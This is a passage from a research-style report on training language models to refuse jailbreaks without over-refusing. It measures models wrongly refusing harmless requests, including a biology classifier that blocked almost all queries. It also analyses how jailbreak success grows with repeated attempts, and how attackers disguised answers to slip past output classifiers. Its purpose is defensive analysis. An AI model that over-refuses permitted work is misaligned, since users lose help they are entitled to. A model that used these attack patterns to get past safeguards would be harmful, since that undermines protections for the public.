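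A developer can also use the same harmless prompts in a separate stage before refusal training. Lu and colleagues used this stage to train models to form more distinct internal representations of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, using 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. With ordinary refusal training, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters answered 34% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a large over-refusal test. Adding the 250 harmless prompts to the refusal training raised this to 53%, and using them in the separate first stage raised it to 71%. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts stayed at 94% to 95%. On a Llama 3 model, the first stage lowered scores on some knowledge tests, in one case from 45% to 39%.

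### Pairs that differ only in intent

A harmless example is most informative when it has the same topic as a harmful one and differs only in what the user wants. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) studied an assistant that should refuse to write targeted political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election.

In a first experiment, training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on about 40,000 refusals of harmful political requests raised the share of such requests it refused from 9.47% to 84.75%. Unsafe answers on three broader safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But those tests don't measure wrong refusals of harmless requests, which rose from 2% to 74% on XSTest.

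In a separate experiment, a generator turned harmful training prompts into harmless ones on the same topic. The researchers added 4,986 of these to a training set with 32,405 refusals, then tested the model on 1,539 new pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Wrong refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, but correct refusals of the harmful ones also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. The large gain in refusals therefore came from the refusal data, not from the added harmless prompts.

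With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, training on the pairs prevented about seven wrong refusals for each additional harmful request the model failed to refuse. If only 1 in 1,000 such requests were harmful, it would prevent about 6,900 for each one. But the same method generated both the training and test pairs, and the test used political requests, not jailbreaks.

The rate of wrong refusals also depends on where the helpful answers come from. With about 5,000 harmless prompts from another dataset, the rate on XSTest was 15.2% when the answers came from an outside source and 5.2% when Qwen3 wrote them itself and a judge checked them. Unsafe answers increased modestly.

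### When rewording changes the answer

A model can answer a harmless question and refuse a close paraphrase of it. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested models on about 10,000 prompts, made by rewording 2,000 borderline but harmless ones. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B refused almost the same share, 4.65% and 4.66%. Yet 40.88% of Mistral's refusals counted as seriously inconsistent with its answers to similar prompts, compared with 0.40% of Qwen3's.

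Anonto and colleagues calculated this inconsistency rate by scoring how differently the model processed each refused prompt and the five most similar prompts it had answered, rather than by simply counting changed answers. They treated scores of at least 0.75 as serious. The average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen3, so the hundredfold gap in rates depends heavily on the choice of cut-off.

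The instructions around a request can also affect whether a model refuses it. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested models on judging whether text was offensive. Several refused more often when the prompt didn't require an answer, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 74% of the time under those prompts.

Harmless examples need varied wording, just as attacks do. But a developer can aim for a low average rate of wrong refusals across ordinary wordings, because most users with harmless requests aren't looking for a wording that the model will wrongly refuse. For harmful requests, the wording most likely to get past the refusal matters because attackers look for it.

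### Whether robustness must cost usefulness

More training data cannot remove every trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A nurse and a poisoner could send exactly the same question about lethal doses. If 1% of the people who send it intend harm, a model that has only the text must either help that 1% or refuse the other 99%, unless a partial answer is useful only to the nurse.

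*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) argues that another kind of trade-off exists. It studies small changes to a harmful input that make the model answer instead of refuse, even though it still represents the request as harmful. The paper traces some of these changes to standard parts of the network and concludes that, under certain conditions, eliminating such changes makes the model less useful. Its analysis treats inputs as continuously adjustable, which text is not. Other trade-offs can disappear with more data, as in the problem Raghunathan and colleagues constructed.

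The measured effect of defences on a model's usefulness varies widely. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025) tested seven defences on seven models. Two defences that modify the prompt cut Llama 2's accuracy on a set of questions from 31% to 2% and 3%, but defences of this type slightly improved GPT-4's accuracy. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that its strongest combination of defences cut attack success by 97.4% and usefulness by 9.2%.

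Other work reports better protection with less over-refusal. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning that lowered wrong refusals on XSTest for both a Llama model and GPT-4.1, while additional ordinary safety training raised them. *TERM* (2026) tests a defence applied while the model answers. Compared with seven other defences and with no defence, it had the highest average defence rate and the lowest over-refusal on all three models tested. López-Ávila and colleagues also cite ThinkSafe, a method that trains a model on its own safe answers. It cut unsafe answers on the three broader tests from an average of 26% to about 6%, with 1.2% wrong refusals on XSTest.

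These results don't directly contradict each other. The two studies that found large drops in answer quality tested defences added around existing models. The more favourable studies focus on refusals of harmless prompts, though the intent-aware work also used maths and science tests. The choice of test can hide over-refusal. After imitation training with matched examples, Xue and colleagues' Llama 3 model refused 1% of school maths problems but 59% of the prompts in the hard over-refusal test. Small differences on XSTest also mean little, since one percentage point is two or three prompts.

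The evidence therefore doesn't show that robust refusals always come with the same rate of wrongly refused harmless requests. Better harmless examples can prevent many of these mistakes, but Gupta, Xue and López-Ávila and their colleagues all found in matched comparisons that adding harmless examples let more harmful requests through.

Anthropic faced this choice with the biology safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. The safeguards use a separate classifier that sends blocked requests to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company initially blocked almost all biology queries and accepted many false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic. Such caution can drive users away. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes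 requests between models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, created new training data from them and retrained the classifier. This cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no figure. The classifier also continued to block professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same request can help develop a medicine or a weapon. For that work, the company plans to give trusted researchers separate access, which adds information about the user that the request doesn't contain.

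## From a target failure rate to a data budget

GPT-5.6's failure rate of 0.05% against GPT-Red's direct prompt injections applies to a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 0.05%, an attacker has an even chance of success after 1,386 attempts and a 95% chance after about 6,000.

### Some requests break much sooner than others

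That calculation treats every request as equally hard to break. If pᵢ is the chance that a single attempt breaks request i, the share of requests broken within k attempts is

1 − the average of (1 − pᵢ)^k over all requests.

For a given average success rate, repeated attempts break the largest share of requests when all requests are equally hard. When difficulty varies, they break fewer requests in total but break the easiest ones much sooner.

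On any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with k. The average over many requests shrinks more slowly, because the requests still unbroken are increasingly the hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that, for both maths problems and jailbreaks, the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a fixed power of the number of attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the pᵢ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The unbroken share then falls roughly as k^(−a) for some constant a. With a = 0.5, halving the unbroken share takes four times as many attempts. Using 100 samples, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage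 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is fixed. Biroli sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 400 harmful requests to two Qwen2.5 chat models. The exponent kept rising, from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Biroli's model gives each request a barrier, −ln pᵢ, and assumes that the barriers follow a normal distribution. Fitted on at most 100 altered versions of each request, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken after many more attempts to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

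How much the barriers vary between requests matters as much as their average. Biroli's fitted constants imply that about 5% of attempts typically succeed on both models. But after 100 attempts per request, about 3% of requests would remain unbroken on the 3-billion-parameter model and about 37% on the 7-billion-parameter model, because its barriers vary much more.

The next table shows what such variation would mean for a model with an average success rate of 0.05%. The middle row uses the larger Qwen model's spread, which may differ from that of other models.

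| Success rates per attempt | Broken after 100 attempts each | After 1,386 | After 10,000 | Attempts for an even chance on the easiest 1% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% for every request | 4.9% | 50% | 99% | 1,386 |
| Spread as on the larger Qwen model | 3.9% | 26% | 61% | about 110 or fewer |
| 5% for one request in 100, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 14 |

An attacker will usually do worse than the simple formula predicts if they need an answer to one particular request, but can do far better than it predicts if they will take any harmful answer.

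The shapes of Biroli's curves are more reliable than their absolute levels, because automated judges can disagree widely about how many answers are unsafe. One judge flagged 4.4% of a set of answers as unsafe, and another flagged 0.3% of the same answers. People agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The model also covers only attackers who don't learn from earlier refusals.

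Success rates vary widely by type of request on leading models too. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, counting a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Across two attack families, 8.19% of attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1. The rate was zero for requests to exploit software flaws and 45.6% for requests about psychological manipulation. An attack program that could refine its prompts over three steps got more than half of its successes on the first step, against both Fable 5.1 and the earlier Fable 5. If every step had the same small chance of success on every request, the first would account for about a third.

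People also find some questions easier to break than others. In the bug-bounty programme that *Constitutional Classifiers* describes, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest of ten questions and four on the hardest.

Attempts also differ in how much compute they need. On Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, *Risk Under Pressure* found that breaking half the requests took about 18 times as much compute with GCG as with published templates. For a safety-trained version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, the compute needed with templates varied about fivefold between kinds of harm. Harassment needed the most and cybercrime the least. Safety training had raised the overall compute needed by 16%, but it made attacks on cybercrime requests more effective per unit of compute.

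Further attempts sometimes barely raise an attack's success rate. When *Risk Under Pressure* took attack strings developed on a small Qwen model and tried them on a larger one, the success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at 15%. A defender therefore needs the whole curve of success rate against number of attempts, broken down by type of request, to interpret a low average rate.

### From error to examples

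Suppose the failure rate falls in proportion to n^(−r), where n is the number of training examples. Lowering it then multiplies the data requirement by

(old failure rate / new failure rate)^(1/r).

Cutting the failure rate from 5% to 0.05% is a hundredfold reduction. That takes 100 times as many examples if r = 1, and 10,000 times as many if r = 0.5.

Both exponents appear in learning theory, where the bounds for robust PAC learning grow as 1/ε if some available classifier has no robust error, and as 1/ε² otherwise. But these worst-case guarantees don't predict how quickly a language model improves.

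The best refusal data suggest a slower rate than either. In WildJailbreak's experiments with mixed plain and disguised requests, the failure rate on generated disguises fell roughly as n^(−0.4) between 2,000 and 60,000 examples. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction would take about 100,000 times as much data. This estimate comes from five training runs on one small model. Even the largest run left a failure rate 34 times the target.

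The clearest evidence for r = 1 comes from probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labelled examples. Their measure of error is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen pair of examples, one from each class, in the wrong order. For one type of probe, it followed

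error = F + (0.5 − F) · B / (B + n√N),

where N is the language model's size in billions of parameters, B is a fitted constant, and F is a floor that depends on N. The gap between the error and the floor shrinks in proportion to 1/n once n is large. For a simpler probe it shrinks as n^(−0.61).

The floor is the main obstacle. For a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters telling true statements from false ones, the formula gives an error of 7.6% with 10,000 labels and 5.9% with a million. Larger models have lower floors, but halving the floor on this task takes a model about 23 times larger.

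These probes classify text and don't write refusals, so their constants can't be applied to refusal training. Refusal training may still have its own floors on the failure rate, for instance from attack families missing from the data. If a model fails on half of the attacks from those families, they can make up at most 0.1% of all attacks for the overall failure rate to be 0.05%.

### Showing that a model meets the target

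A tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This follows from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p. Showing a rate below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 trials without a failure. With one failure, the tester needs about 9,500 trials in total, and with two, about 12,600.

A model needs a failure rate well below the target to pass reliably. One with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the allowed rate, would get through 6,000 trials without a failure only 55% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model would need a failure rate about 58 times lower than the target.

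The trials must also be independent. The model in the last row of the table fails on 5% of attempts at one request in 100 and never on the rest. If a tester chooses 60 requests at random and tries each 100 times, there is a 55% chance that none of the 60 is breakable and all 6,000 trials are clean. Under the 3/n rule, a model with this average failure rate should pass only 5% of the time, which is correct when the tester tries 6,000 different requests once each.

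If the target is instead that attackers can break at most 0.05% of requests within 100 attempts, the test takes 6,000 requests and 600,000 attempts. A judge that misses one in five successful attacks raises the requirement from 6,000 trials to 7,500. One that wrongly flags 0.1% of safe answers produces about six false alarms in 6,000 trials, which people have to check.

Even a flawless test covers only the attacks it samples. Franco sent Claude Fable 5 almost 47,000 attacks that used fixed disguises, and 17 succeeded, a rate of 0.04% that would appear to meet the target. An attack program that adapted its prompts broke 5.02% of requests on the same model, about 140 times the success rate per attempt.

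Testing each attack family separately takes 6,000 trials per family, or 240,000 for 40 families. Testing each family on each of 50 topics raises the total to 12 million. So it can take more attacks to show that a model meets a strict target than to train it.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose a developer wants 50 examples for every combination of 50 harmful topics and 40 attack families. That makes

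50 × 40 × 50 = 100,000 examples.

These round numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of what any model needs. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Examples | Compared with the starting budget |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 100,000 | 1 |
| A model ten times larger | 38,000 | 0.38 |
| One harmless counterpart for every harmful request | 200,000 | 2 |
| Every pair of attack families as well | 2,050,000 | 20.5 |
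| Every pair and every set of three | 26,750,000 | 267.5 |

The total depends most on the assumption about combining attacks. Forty attack families form 780 pairs, which add 1.95 million examples across 50 topics. If a model that resists two families separately also resists them together, the developer can skip these examples. Otherwise, it may be enough to test each pair on five topics instead of 50, which would add only 195,000 examples.

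The reduction in data from using a larger model is based on Canale's estimate for spam classifiers, which may not apply to refusals, and it doesn't count the extra compute. The budget is about 1.6 million examples with all pairs, harmless counterparts and the larger model included.

The target failure rate could affect the amount of data needed even more than the combinations do. If the starting budget reduces the failure rate to 5%, reaching 0.05% would take 10 million examples at r = 1 and a billion at r = 0.5.

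Useful attacks also become harder to find as the model improves. If a developer trains only on attacks that beat the current model, finding 100,000 of them takes 2 million attempts when 5% succeed and 200 million when 0.05% succeed. A trained attacker can search more efficiently, but the last failures will still be the hardest to find.

### When more refusals are the wrong response

A budget of hundreds of millions of examples usually means the developer should change something other than the amount of data. For example, a later stage of training may have damaged refusals the model had already learned. *Risk Under Pressure* tested Tulu 3, a public model, after each training stage. Within ten attempts, published attack templates got past the model's refusals on 50% of requests after it was trained by imitation, 67% after training on preferences, and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks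 with checkable answers. A developer who tested only the final model might collect more refusal examples when changing the later stages would work better.

Training on successful attacks may also fail to carry over to other settings. In preliminary experiments for *Constitutional Classifiers*, it didn't generalise reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. The researchers instead built a separate input classifier, which checks the prompt, and a separate output classifier, which checks the answer as the model writes it.

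Adding classifiers lowers the overall failure rate because an attack must get past both the model and the classifiers. If a model fails on 5% of attacks and the classifiers miss 1% of those, only 0.05% get through. Getting this hundredfold reduction from classifiers may be much easier than making the model itself a hundred times more robust. However, the 1% miss rate must hold for attacks that have already beaten the model, and attackers will look for ones that beat both.

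On a random tenth of the prompts from the bug-bounty programme, a model without safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time. Safety training lowered this to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The starting rate was probably low because red-teamers had softened their questions to get past the classifiers. This version of the classifiers also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version let through fewer attacks and had a false-alarm rate of about 1.7%.

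An output classifier doesn't have to recognise every disguised request if it can recognise a harmful answer. Attackers responded by disguising the answers too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore uses a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. Disguising answers had a drawback for attackers, because it made the model less accurate. Two such attacks lowered its accuracy on a hard science test from 74% to 49% and 32%.

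The newest system screens all traffic with a probe and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. It refused 0.05% of requests in ordinary use, which measures over-refusal and is unrelated to the 0.05% attack success rate above. Training the probe on more than a quarter of the available examples didn't improve it. Combining the probe with the larger classifier improved performance, partly because the two made different mistakes.

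Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on this system and found one serious vulnerability, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design. But if the new system were no better, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none, even treating the attempts as independent, so the count alone is weak evidence of improvement.

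### Retraining after a few attacks

A developer can also accept that new attacks will succeed and try to stop each one quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful example from each of six attack strategies, had a language model write up to 1,000 variants of each example, and fine-tuned an input classifier on the variants. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average without the variants, and about 1.3% of the time with 1,000 per strategy.

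In the budget above, this would reduce the number of attacks that people have to find from 100,000 to as few as 40, one for each family. The test included altered forms of the six strategies but no new strategies, so a developer would still need to notice each new family.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026. After people confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, language models expand them to about 4,000, half harmful and half harmless. The system checks these, selects some, and retrains a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier on the new and old data together. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help. The exception was an attack in a language that the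 models writing the examples handled poorly.

The selection includes every example that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus a sample of the easy ones. The table compares this selection with other choices for two threats.

| Threat | Training data | New examples | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | Before retraining | none | 42.6% | 17.8% |
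| | Everything generated | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| | Hard examples only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| | Hard and some easy | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Role-play | Before retraining | none | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| | Everything generated | 4,000 | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| | Hard examples only | 1,674 | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| | Hard and some easy | 2,235 | 97.7% | 1.7% |

For role-play, the original classifier already caught almost every harmful request but blocked two-thirds of the harmless ones, so adding only harmful examples would not have helped.

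The system has to detect a threat before it can respond. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which updates itself when a prompt looks unlike its training data, needed a median of only two training steps to reach its best defence against new attacks. But it never updated when Ming and colleagues tested it on two new kinds of misinformation, because the wording looked ordinary.

Rapid retraining doesn't reach 0.05% by itself either. With the selected data, the retrained classifiers in the table still missed 1.1% and 2.3% of harmful requests. If the chat model behind them refused 95% of those missed requests, the combined failure rate would be around 0.1%.

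The delay matters too. If people try a new attack 100 times an hour and it works half the time, it succeeds 1,200 times in 24 hours, plus any successes before someone notices it. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend rapid response mainly where each success does little harm or an attacker needs many successes. If a single answer could cause severe harm, the developer has to block the attack the first time anyone tries it.
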